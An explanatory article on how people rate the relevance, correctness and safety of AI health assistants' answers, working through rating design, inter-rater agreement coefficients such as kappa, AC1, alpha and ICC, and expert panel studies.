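# Human Relevance Ratings of AI Health Answers: Rating Design, Rater Agreement and Sample Size

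## What people rate when they evaluate a health assistant

An AI health assistant is a computer program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Many ChatGPT users use it this way, and some companies build narrower tools for clinics and patients. Many assistants look up documents, such as abstracts of medical studies, before they write an answer. To evaluate assistants, developers and outside researchers ask people, called raters, to grade the documents and the answers. Raters may be experts with clinical training or lay people without it. They often grade relevance, meaning how far a document or an answer addresses the question, and they often use a scale of three to five steps.

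*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one health reason and 25 percent use them to work out what is causing symptoms. OpenAI said in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

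### From claim to answer

A tester might enter the claim "Ibuprofen is a safe painkiller all through pregnancy" into an assistant. Here, a "claim" is any statement or question a tester enters. This one is false, as doctors advise against ibuprofen from about the twentieth week because it can harm the baby's kidneys.

The assistant starts by searching a collection of texts and keeping the few that match best. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) searched 23.9 million PubMed articles, along with textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and kept the top 16 passages for each question. The search program ranks texts by their similarity to the query, so it can return passages that use similar words but cover a different subject. When Kim and colleagues entered a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages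 about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and one of their two models used that material in its answer.

The language model then receives the claim and the retrieved documents and writes an answer, usually with citations. Engineers call this whole system retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A person can grade at several points in the process.

One thing people rate is the retrieved document. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) describes the three labels that raters used in TREC-COVID, a 2020 contest between search systems for coronavirus research. A relevant article had to answer the question on its own, though it did not need to cover everything. A partially relevant article answered part of the question, and a reader would have to combine it with other information. All other articles were not relevant. For the ibuprofen claim, a review of painkillers in pregnancy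 would be relevant and a trial in knee arthritis would not. Two careful raters could well disagree about a trial of ibuprofen for pain just after childbirth.

Raters can also check each sentence of an answer against the passage it cites, as they did in a more recent contest described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). Full support counts 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. For example, an answer might have three sentences, where the first is partly supported by the passage it cites, the second is fully supported by a different passage, and the third cites nothing. The scores add up to 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives 0.75, which measures how good the citations are. Dividing by the three sentences gives 0.5, which measures how much of the answer is supported.

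The rater can also give the whole answer a single verdict. The choice of unit can change the results considerably. Kim and colleagues had clinicians judge answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with and without retrieval. When they counted an answer as factual only if every statement in it was, 68.0 percent of answers passed without retrieval and 62.0 percent with it, a drop of six points. Using the same judgments, the share of individual statements that were factual dropped by 1.6 points. One false statement is enough to fail a long answer, so a small change in the number of errors has a larger effect on the whole-answer count.

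Grading at every point takes a lot of work. Kim and colleagues used 200 questions and listed the facts that any adequate answer to each must contain, 1,924 in all. Checking 16 passages per question against those facts took 30,784 judgments, and the full study took 80,482 judgments from eighteen medical students, residents and clinical fellows. Most researchers do much less. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies of health systems that retrieve documents. The researchers assessed the retrieved material separately from the final answer in only 47 of these studies, and in only 12 they checked whether the citations were real and supported the text.

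### Relevance, correctness, completeness and harm

A relevance rating does not measure whether an answer is true. Four invented answers to the ibuprofen claim show how much an answer's relevance and truth can differ.

| Answer | On topic | Correct | Complete | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, ibuprofen is safe at every stage of pregnancy." | Yes | No | No | Serious |
| "Doctors usually suggest paracetamol before ibuprofen in pregnancy." | Yes | Yes | No: the warning about later pregnancy is missing | Possible, if the reader goes on taking ibuprofen |
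| "Avoid ibuprofen from about week 20, because it can harm the baby's kidneys. The drug first went on sale in 1989." | Yes | Wrong date (it was 1969) | Yes | None |
| "Ibuprofen belongs to the same family of drugs as naproxen." | Barely | Yes | No | Little |

The top row is awkward because a conscientious rater has to give that answer full marks if the instructions ask only whether it addresses the claim. The same problem arises with documents, since an abstract can be directly about ibuprofen in pregnancy and still reach a wrong conclusion.

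Kim and colleagues found a real case of this kind, also about ibuprofen. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose and cited a study in which volunteers took that amount. The citation was on topic and the dose matched, but the study did not support the claim because it measured how the body handles the drug and did not look at which dose is safest.

To keep such passages from scoring well, Kim and colleagues defined relevance more strictly than the TREC-COVID organisers did. They counted a passage as relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one of the essential facts for that question. By that standard, only 21.8 percent of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31 percent of the questions had no relevant passage among their top 16. Raters who judged only whether a passage was on topic would presumably have passed more of them, so relevance scores from different studies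 are hard to compare without reading both sets of instructions.

Relevance and correctness are somewhat related. In answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 94.0 percent of the statements that cited a relevant passage were factual, compared with 85.3 percent of those that cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1 and 95.2 percent. The stronger model was nearly always right even when it cited an irrelevant passage, probably because it had already learned the fact in training. Grading the relevance of its documents would therefore give little information about whether its answers were true.

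Raters overlook completeness more easily than any other quality, because an answer with a gap can still read well. Kim and colleagues point out that omitting a contraindication (a reason why a particular patient should not take a drug) can cause harm even when the rest of the answer is right. Their list of essential facts is partly meant to reveal such gaps.

Harm depends on what a reader would do next, so raters cannot simply infer it from the other qualities. In a smaller part of the same study, two dermatology residents reviewed lists of possible diagnoses for 40 patient records. They judged 46.7 percent of the top three suggestions appropriate when the system used an improved form of retrieval, 40.8 percent with ordinary retrieval and 36.7 percent with none. All three versions missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases. Forty cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from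 these differences, but measuring only appropriateness would not have revealed the missed diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues found a formal assessment of safety in only 45 of their 157 studies.

Evaluators can grade many other qualities. Hua, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, merged eleven existing frameworks for judging health chatbots into 271 questions, covering topics from privacy to how well the tool fits a clinic's routine. They also note that no single framework is widely accepted. A team planning a rating study therefore has to choose which qualities to rate and define them itself.

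### Why people do the grading

Some tests, such as multiple-choice exams, don't need people to read the answers because a computer can score them against an answer key. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way on 308 exam-style questions, and it answered 71.1 percent correctly without retrieval and 70.5 percent with it.

Free-text health answers can't be graded with a simple answer key, because a good answer can take many forms. Software can count the words an answer shares with a doctor's model answer, but "ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy" and "ibuprofen is not safe in late pregnancy" differ by a single word. Checking answers against a list of essential facts works better, though someone still has to decide which facts are essential and whether an answer contains them. When a medical student sorted 293 facts into essential and optional for Kim and colleagues, the student's choices matched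 GPT-4o's on 80.9 percent of them. Researchers increasingly use language models for part of the grading too, and they then need human grades to check the models against.

HealthBench is OpenAI's large set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians who judged the same answer by the same criterion disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

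### Comparing two configurations

Developers usually evaluate a health assistant to decide which of two versions to keep. Each version is a configuration, meaning a particular combination of model, prompt, search method and number of documents fetched. In a configuration comparison, testers run the same claims through two configurations and compare the grades. If the configurations differ in only one respect and the gap in grades is too large to be luck, the testers can attribute the gap to that change.

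If a strict doctor grades one configuration and a lenient doctor the other, the difference between the doctors looks like a difference between the systems. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by giving all four answers to a question (two models, each with and without retrieval) to the same rater, in random order. They also deleted the reference list at the end of each answer so that raters could not easily tell which answers had used retrieval. Statisticians call a design crossed when every rater grades every configuration on the same claims.

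A small team might compare two configurations, A and B, that differ only in the search query. A searches with the claim exactly as the user typed it, and B has the model rephrase the claim first. The team picks ten health claims, including the ibuprofen claim, and each configuration fetches three documents per claim, for a total of 60 documents. The same two raters grade every document 0 (not relevant), 1 (partly relevant) or 2 (relevant), which makes 120 ratings. The TREC-COVID organisers assumed that a rater could judge 50 articles on one topic in an hour, so each rater here needs a little over an hour, or somewhat longer because the topic keeps changing.

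Configuration A averages 1.37 and configuration B averages 1.67. In points, A's documents collected 82 out of a possible 120 and B's collected 100.

The team would like to ship B, which has the higher average, but these ratings don't settle whether it is better. A single claim can add as many as 12 points to either system's total, so two of the ten claims could account for the whole gap of 18 while the other eight came out level. The average also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, although the grades only put the documents in order. The two raters will not have agreed on every document, and an agreement coefficient would measure how far they did. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a gap of 0.30 on ten claims is more than luck. All 120 ratings are also of documents, not of the answer the user reads.

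People who run such tests disagree about how the team should have used its raters' time. Some would have a panel of experts score whole answers, because a patient acts on the whole answer. Others would use the same hours to rate many more claims, with only one or two ratings for each. Some would replace the graded scale with small yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer warns about ibuprofen after week 20 of pregnancy. Others would look most closely at the documents on which the two raters differed, since disagreement between competent raters can be informative about the claim or the instructions.

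## How agreement between raters is measured

The team comparing configurations A and B has two grades for each of its 60 documents, one from each rater. Before relying much on the averages, the team can check how often the raters gave the same grade, usually with a square table that has one rater's grades down the side and the other's along the top.

| | Rater 2: 0 | Rater 2: 1 | Rater 2: 2 | Total |
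|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: 0** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| **Rater 1: 1** | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| **Rater 1: 2** | 1 | 5 | 32 | 38 |
| **Total** | 7 | 14 | 39 | 60 |

Every document falls in one cell. The raters gave the same grade to the 4 + 6 + 32 = 42 documents on the diagonal, so exact agreement is 42/60 = 0.70. Of the other 18 documents, 16 got grades one step apart and two got a 0 from one rater and a 2 from the other.

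Exact agreement is easy to understand, but it overstates how well raters agree when one grade is very common. Here each rater gave a 2 to nearly two thirds of the documents. If they had assigned their twos at random, they would still have matched on about 25 documents. The 22.5 percent disagreement among HealthBench physicians also doesn't account for chance agreement, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the physicians said yes.

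Most agreement coefficients therefore subtract the agreement that luck would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative number. However, "chance" has several reasonable definitions.

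### Three definitions of chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). Cohen asked how often two raters would match if each kept their own mix of grades but handed the grades out at random. For each grade, one multiplies the two raters' shares, and then adds up the results:

(8/60 × 7/60) + (14/60 × 14/60) + (38/60 × 39/60) = 0.482

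Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.482) / (1 − 0.482) = 0.42, which means the raters achieved 42 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

In *Free-Marginal Multirater Kappa* (2005), Justus Randolph objected that nobody tells raters how many of each grade to give, so their totals should not affect the chance term. Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing rater is equally likely to pick any grade. With three grades, chance agreement is always 1/3, so an observed agreement of 0.70 gives a coefficient of (0.70 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.55. Adding a fourth grade that neither rater used would lower chance agreement to 1/4 and raise the coefficient to 0.60, even though every rating stayed the same.

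The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a third definition in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability and Its Variance in the Presence of High Agreement* (2008). Gwet's coefficient, AC1, assumes that raters guess only on the hard items and that their matches on easy ones owe nothing to luck. It estimates how much guessing went on from how evenly the grades spread out. One averages the two raters' shares for each grade, which here gives 0.125, 0.233 and 0.642, multiplies each share by one minus itself, adds the products and divides by the number of grades minus one:

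(0.109 + 0.179 + 0.230) / 2 = 0.259

AC1 is (0.70 − 0.259) / (1 − 0.259) = 0.60. When nearly all the grades are the same, the formula treats guessing as rare and subtracts very little for chance agreement.

### Partial credit for near misses

All three coefficients count a 1 against a 2 as badly as a 0 against a 2. For ordered grades that seems too strict, and Cohen published a weighted kappa in 1968 that gives partial credit. It is easier to write in terms of disagreement:

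weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

With linear weights, a one-step disagreement counts as 0.5 and a two-step disagreement counts as 1. The 16 one-step disagreements and 2 two-step disagreements add up to 10, or 0.167 per document. Given each rater's totals, chance alone would produce about 21.5 one-step and 9.6 two-step disagreements, a weighted average of 0.339 per document. Linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.167/0.339 = 0.51.

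Quadratic weights square the distance, so a one-step difference between two ratings counts a quarter as much as a two-step difference. Observed disagreement falls to 0.10 and chance disagreement to 0.25, which gives an agreement score of 0.60. The score is higher with quadratic weights because most of the raters' differences were small. Whoever chooses the weights has to judge how serious a small difference is, because the data can't determine that.

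Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed alpha from 1970 onwards for studies in which people sort newspaper articles and other texts into categories. Alpha also compares observed with chance disagreement, but it lets the user choose the distance between grades. The interval version uses the squared difference, so the observed disagreement is (16 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 60 = 0.40. The chance disagreement is 1.008, the average squared difference over every possible pair among all 120 ratings (15 zeros, 28 ones and 77 twos), regardless of who gave them. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/1.008 = 0.60. With a distance that treats all disagreements alike, the same table gives an alpha of 0.43, close to plain kappa. Alpha's practical advantage is that it works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, for example when a rater skips some documents.

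| Coefficient | What it counts as chance | Credit for a one-step miss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Nothing | None | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own mix of grades, at random | None | 0.42 |
| Linear weighted kappa | The same | Half | 0.51 |
| Randolph's kappa | Even guessing among the grades | None | 0.55 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Each rater's own mix of grades, at random | Three quarters | 0.60 |
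| Gwet's AC1 | Guessing on the hard items only | None | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | Random pairs from all ratings pooled | Three quarters | 0.60 |

Three of the coefficients equal 0.60, partly by coincidence. Alpha and quadratic kappa reach that value because they penalize small disagreements less than large ones, while AC1 penalizes all disagreements equally but subtracts less for chance agreement. A reported "agreement of 0.60" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the coefficient.

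### The kappa paradox

Suppose the team had instead asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether each document is about the claim at all. Both raters say yes to 54 of the 60 documents. Rater 1 alone says yes to three, rater 2 alone says yes to another three, and they never both say no. Exact agreement is therefore 54/60, or 0.90.

Each rater said yes to 57 documents, or 95 percent, and the two agreed on 90 percent. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, slightly worse than chance. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the coefficient is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

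Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem, now called the kappa paradox, in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). It occurs because one answer is much more common than the other. If the 54 matches had been split evenly between yes and no, exact agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.80.

Ratings are often lopsided in tests of good systems because most of the answers are acceptable, and the paradox appears regularly in recent studies. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of published papers. The task resembles rating health answers, since an expert reads a statement and decides whether it is right, whether it matters and whether the evidence supports it. For 27 of the papers, two scientists judged the criticisms independently.

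| Question about each criticism | Criticisms judged twice | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? (yes/no) | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Is it significant? (three grades) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? (yes/no) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Of the three questions, significance has the highest kappa but the lowest AC1 by a wide margin, so the two coefficients differ on which question was hardest to agree on. On correctness, kappa's formula puts the agreement expected by chance at about 80 percent, and AC1's puts it at about 20 percent. Kim, Yoon and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure because the raters' answers were so lopsided.

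*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. A language model labelled thousands of health questions by risk, purpose and topic, and two physicians rated how reasonable the labels were for 80 of those questions on a five-point scale. The physicians gave identical ratings 83 to 87 percent of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18, because almost every rating was a 4 or a 5. Rajkomar and colleagues call the low kappa a known artefact and interpret the ratings as genuine consensus. That seems mostly fair, as their main claim is that both physicians approved of the labels. Their statement that disagreements were always borderline fits less well with their figures, since 3 to 6 percent of the paired ratings were two or more points apart.

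Comparing kappas for different rating questions within a study can also mislead. Rajkomar and colleagues had two language models label the same 4,967 health questions. The models agreed on whether the question needed clarifying in 92.8 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.17, and on the medical specialty in 80.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.79. Because there are many specialties, two models rarely choose the same one by chance, so kappa discounts their agreement on specialty much less.

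### Should kappa be replaced?

The argument for replacing kappa is that it depends on both how well the raters agree and how much the items vary. If a team improves its assistant until nearly every document is relevant, kappa will fall even if the raters are as careful as before. Kappas from two studies with different mixes of good and bad answers aren't directly comparable. AC1 and Randolph's kappa are more stable, and they fit most people's intuition that 90 percent agreement is good.

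The argument against AC1 is that it can be high even when raters are guessing. Two people who tick "yes" at random on 95 percent of documents, without reading them, will match about 90.5 percent of the time. Their kappa is 0, which is appropriate because they agree only by chance, but their AC1 is about 0.90. A defender of AC1 can reply that real raters don't behave like this, and that a shared yes on an obvious item is not luck. Both sides have a point, because they disagree about what the raters were doing, and a table with 54 shared yeses and no shared noes could come from either guessing or careful rating.

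The raters in the table never agreed on a "no", so their ratings give no evidence that they can identify bad documents. The published figures from Kim, Yoon and colleagues allow a rough version of the same check. If the paired scientists rejected about equal shares of the criticisms, then when one marked a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. When one marked the evidence insufficient, the other agreed about one time in five. An AC1 of 0.86 does not reflect this low agreement on negative ratings.

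Kappa can still be high when one category is much more common than the other. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, asked six chatbots 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease and had five clinicians judge each of the 252 answers safe or potentially unsafe. Only 11.9 percent were judged potentially unsafe, close to the share of criticisms that the scientists marked incorrect. But Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two raters, was 0.854, because the clinicians mostly flagged the same answers. They had a written list of the essential content and clinically relevant errors for each question, a 90-minute training session and a practice round on 30 other answers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues held no training session, and their scientists were judging a less precisely defined question.

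On balance, kappa seems worth keeping for health ratings, where the rare grade is often the one given to dangerous answers. AC1 is useful as a second measure. Agreement calculated separately for each grade is better than either. It is twice the number of items on which both raters chose the grade, divided by the total number of times the two raters chose it. In the yes-or-no example, this gives 108/114 = 0.95 for yes and 0 for no, and readers can interpret these figures without deciding how to correct for chance agreement.

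### One rater and the average of a panel

Kappa suits a handful of categories. For longer scales, and for scores that several raters average, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). Patrick Shrout and Fleiss set out the standard versions in *Intraclass Correlations: Uses in Assessing Rater Reliability* (1979). The version most relevant here splits the variation in the ratings into real differences between items, differences in how strict the raters are, and leftover noise:

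ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + noise variance)

In the 60-document table, the raters are almost equally strict, with average ratings of 1.50 and 1.53. Differences between documents contribute 0.305 to the variance, and rater strictness and noise together contribute 0.200. The ICC is the documents' share of the total, 0.305 / 0.505 = 0.60. This is nearly the same as quadratic weighted kappa because both use squared differences.

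That figure describes one rater's grades. If the team averages its two raters for each document, their errors partly cancel and the unwanted variance halves, so the ICC becomes 0.305 / 0.405 = 0.75. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the general rule in 1910. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The clinicians' ratings of the kidney disease answers provide a check on the formula. For accuracy, rated on a five-point scale, Yu and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the mean of five. The formula gives 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588 = 0.902. For empathy they reported 0.552 and 0.860, and the formula again gives the second from the first. The higher ICC therefore adds no evidence about the clinicians, because it follows from the lower one and the number of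 raters.

Yu and colleagues compared chatbots on five-rater averages, so the panel's agreement figure suited their study. The panel figure of 0.902 would be the wrong one for a clinic that has a single nephrologist check its assistant, because the single-rater figures for accuracy and empathy are both below 0.75, the minimum Yu and colleagues treated as acceptable.

With enough raters, a panel's average rating will have high reliability at almost any level of individual agreement. If one rater's reliability is 0.30, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.81, and the average of 21 has 0.90. Averaging does not correct mistakes that the raters share, for example if they all learned the same outdated advice.

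Some studies publish only the panel figure. Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, had two surgeons grade 120 chatbot answers about complications of wisdom-tooth removal. For the overall quality score, they report the ICC of the two-surgeon average, which ranges from 0.904 to 0.930 depending on the chatbot. Reversing the Spearman-Brown formula, by dividing the panel figure by two minus that figure, gives 0.82 to 0.87 for a single surgeon, which is still high. But the lower ends of the confidence intervals fall from 0.717–0.799 to 0.56–0.67.

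The ICC has its own version of the kappa paradox, because it falls when the documents are more alike, even if the raters are no less accurate. If the variance between the 60 documents were halved and the raters made exactly the same errors, the ICC for one rater would drop from 0.60 to 0.43. The same problem arises when a team compares two well-tuned configurations, since there is little difference for raters to detect. Whether low agreement then makes the comparison unreliable depends largely on how many claims the team tests.

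### Counting grades one step apart as agreement

Exact agreement is often low on longer scales, and many researchers also report the share of ratings that were the same or one step apart. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had two critical care clinicians grade two emergency triage tools on 40 cases, using a six-point scale for 13 qualities such as clarity and diagnostic accuracy. For the tool that combined a statistical model with fixed questions, the clinicians gave identical grades 48.7 percent of the time and grades within one point 88.8 percent of the time. For the tool that used only a language model, the figures were 67.9 and 98.5 percent. Heerschap and colleagues conclude that most disagreements were minor.

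The share of grades within one point of each other is useful to know, because a 5 against a 6 on a six-point scale is probably a minor difference. Only 21 of the 1,040 pairs of grades were three or more points apart. But a looser standard makes agreement by chance more likely. Two raters who pick grades at random, with every grade equally likely, will land within one point of each other 44 percent of the time on a six-point scale, 52 percent on a five-point scale and 78 percent on a three-point scale.

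Chance agreement is higher when raters favor some grades over others. The clinicians' average grade for the language-model tool was 5.75 out of 6. Two raters who ignored the cases and gave sixes 80 percent of the time, fives 15 percent and fours 5 percent would also average 5.75. They would match exactly on 66.5 percent of ratings and come within one point on 92 percent. This comparison is crude, because the true mix of grades surely differed from this one and varied between the qualities being rated. Still, it makes the observed 67.9 percent exact agreement look much less impressive, and the 98.5 percent agreement within one point somewhat less.

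Counting ratings one step apart as agreement is nearly useless on the team's own 0-to-2 scale, because only a 0 paired with a 2 counts as disagreement. This would put agreement at 97 percent (58 of the 60 documents), but chance alone would give 84 percent.

Whether a one-step disagreement is minor also depends on how researchers use the grades. In *DIYHealth Suite*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to judge models' answers to 500 home-care questions on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). One of their main results is how often each model came first, so an agreement figure that treated 1 and 2 as the same grade would hide the disagreement that matters most to that result.

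### Labels and intervals

Many papers describe coefficients in words, nearly always those that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted in the same paper that the divisions were arbitrary and offered them as a convenience for discussing one worked example.

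Researchers now treat these labels much like grades, but apply them inconsistently. Yu and colleagues call a kappa of 0.854 "substantial", though it belongs in the top band, "almost perfect". Kim, Yoon and colleagues apply the labels to both kappa and AC1, so the scientists' agreement about correctness is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Landis and Koch defined their bands for kappa, and a coefficient that subtracts less for chance reaches the upper bands more easily. The bands can also hide differences between coefficients. In the 60-document table, everything from plain kappa at 0.42 to quadratic kappa at 0.60 counts as "moderate".

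A label also hides how uncertain the number is. Cohen's 1960 paper gives a simple approximation for the standard error of kappa, the typical size of its sampling error:

standard error = √( observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (n × (1 − chance agreement)²) )

With n = 60 documents, the standard error is √(0.21 / 16.1) = 0.114. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the kappa of 0.42, from 0.20 to 0.64. A longer formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Brian Everitt published in 1969 gives 0.22 to 0.62. Both intervals include values that Landis and Koch would call "fair" and values they would call "substantial". With the simpler formula, the interval would extend about 0.32 either side of kappa for 30 documents and about 0.11 for 240.

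Both formulas assume that the documents are independent, but these are not, because each claim has six documents and a claim that confuses the raters probably confuses them on several. The true uncertainty is therefore likely to be larger than the formulas give. One remedy is to draw ten claims at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, recompute the coefficient, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the coefficient varies. With only ten claims, the resulting interval is also rough.

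Confidence intervals for kappa are even less reliable when the event being rated is rare. The two oral surgeons in Karaca and colleagues' study agreed perfectly about which of the 120 answers contained a potentially harmful recommendation, for a kappa of 1.000, but only one answer did. Had one surgeon missed it, they would still have agreed on 119 of 120 answers, and kappa would have been 0. Resampling doesn't solve the problem, because more than a third of the random samples would leave out the one harmful answer, and kappa can't be calculated for those samples. Kappa also couldn't be calculated for whether the chatbot had recognised the complication, because both surgeons said yes for all 120 answers. Karaca and colleagues say the perfect score should be interpreted with caution, a warning many papers omit.

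### What to report

The most useful thing a team can publish is the full table of one rater's grades against the other's. It takes up a few lines, lets readers compute whichever coefficient they prefer, and shows where the raters disagree. In the 60-document table, agreement is 64/77 = 0.83 on grade 2, 12/28 = 0.43 on grade 1, and 8/15 = 0.53 on grade 0. So the raters mostly agree on which documents are relevant but often disagree on which are "partly relevant". A clearer definition of that grade would probably help more than adding a third rater. With more than two raters, the team can publish one table for each pair or release the ratings themselves.

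The team should next report exact agreement, which every reader understands, and one chance-corrected coefficient. For an ordered scale, this should be a weighted coefficient, either quadratic or linear weighted kappa, or alpha if some ratings are missing. The team should choose the coefficient and its weights before anyone grades a document. Otherwise it can pick any figure from 0.42 to 0.60 afterward, or 0.79 if it ignores one-step disagreements, and defend each choice with a respectable citation. If the team will compare averages of both raters' scores, it can also report the ICC for the average alongside the ICC for a single rater.

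The coefficient needs an interval and a note on how the team calculated it. For the running example, the report might read: "Two raters graded 60 documents for ten claims and gave the same grade to 42 (0.70). Quadratic weighted kappa, chosen in advance, was 0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.39 to 0.81, calculated without accounting for the grouping of documents by claim."

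## The case for expert panels scoring whole answers

Many clinical researchers would rather have a few people with clinical training score each finished answer as a whole than have the two raters spend their hour grading 60 abstracts. A patient who asks about ibuprofen in pregnancy acts on the answer and may never look at the documents behind it.

The best argument for using experts is that they can notice what an answer leaves out. Lay raters can judge whether an answer is fluent and on topic, and can look up the facts it states, but nothing in the text prompts them to look up a missing one. For example, "Doctors usually suggest paracetamol before ibuprofen in pregnancy" is true and reads well, but only someone who already knows about ibuprofen's risk to fetal kidneys after week 20 will notice that the warning is missing.

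Experts also know the rules where they work. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior UK diabetes specialists rated answers from a chatbot and from one another. Of the 23 safety flags they explained in writing, 15 were about GLP-1 drugs, and 13 of those were on chatbot answers. The National Health Service (NHS) restricts these diabetes and obesity medicines partly by body mass index. The same advice might be fine in another country, so a fact-checker with no experience of the NHS would probably have passed it.

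The argument for judging the whole answer is that it can mislead even when every statement in it is true. An answer might spend five sentences on safe doses of ibuprofen and mention week 20 of pregnancy only in the last line. Some failures also appear only across a whole exchange. For *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), hearing specialists read complete consultations with 58 simulated patients, half conducted by an AI system and half by practising audiologists. Both raters marked a failure to escalate the case appropriately in 17 of the human consultations and one of the AI's.

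### How researchers run expert panels

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, published between 2023 and July 2025, in which people rated language models' health answers. Of these, 47 had five or fewer raters, including 22 with only one or two. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. The most common format was a five-point scale, used in 24 studies, and other scales ranged from three to twelve points.

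Yang and colleagues sorted the rated qualities into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Relevance ratings covered whether the answer addressed the question (17 studies), whether the reader could act on it (20 studies) and whether it suited the patient's circumstances (8 studies). "Ask your midwife before taking ibuprofen" is easy to act on but barely addresses the claim, so its relevance score would depend on the study's definition. Studies defined "usefulness" even less consistently, so Yang and colleagues classed it under relevance, completeness or clarity depending on each study's definition. Five studies gave no definitions.

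These panels rarely looked for dangerous omissions, even though catching them is the main reason to hire experts. Only 18 of the 71 studies rated safety at all, and only one had raters check whether answers gave appropriate warnings. Raters scored completeness in 37 studies, which could reveal a missing warning, but a missing warning may lower that score no more than any other missing detail.

Researchers most often cited the subjectivity of ratings as a limitation. Those studying tools for clinicians also often said they had too few raters, while those studying information for the public more often mentioned a narrow mix of raters and a lack of standard measures. Some reported that raters interpreted the same criteria differently or struggled to tell neighbouring grades apart. Yang and colleagues add that clinicians sometimes rated qualities their training doesn't equip them well to judge,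 such as comprehensibility and empathy. A nephrologist, for example, can't easily tell whether a frightened patient will understand a paragraph about kidney function. Mixed panels of clinicians and other people, such as patients, seem the natural remedy, and nine studies used them.

### QUEST and CHART

Two recent publications are meant to make these studies more consistent. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and proposed a procedure called QUEST. Its five headings, one for each letter, cover the quality of the information, the model's understanding and reasoning, how it expresses itself, whether its answers could do harm, and how far users trust it. Tam and colleagues list 17 qualities under these headings, and a team picks the ones that matter for its use.

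A team following QUEST first writes down what the model is for, whom it affects and what would count as success. It then recruits and trains raters, who score a set of outputs. Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs and six raters for clinical uses, and 100 outputs and four raters for medical education. They based the output numbers on the 75th percentile of earlier studies, so a team can't tell from them how small a difference its test could detect.

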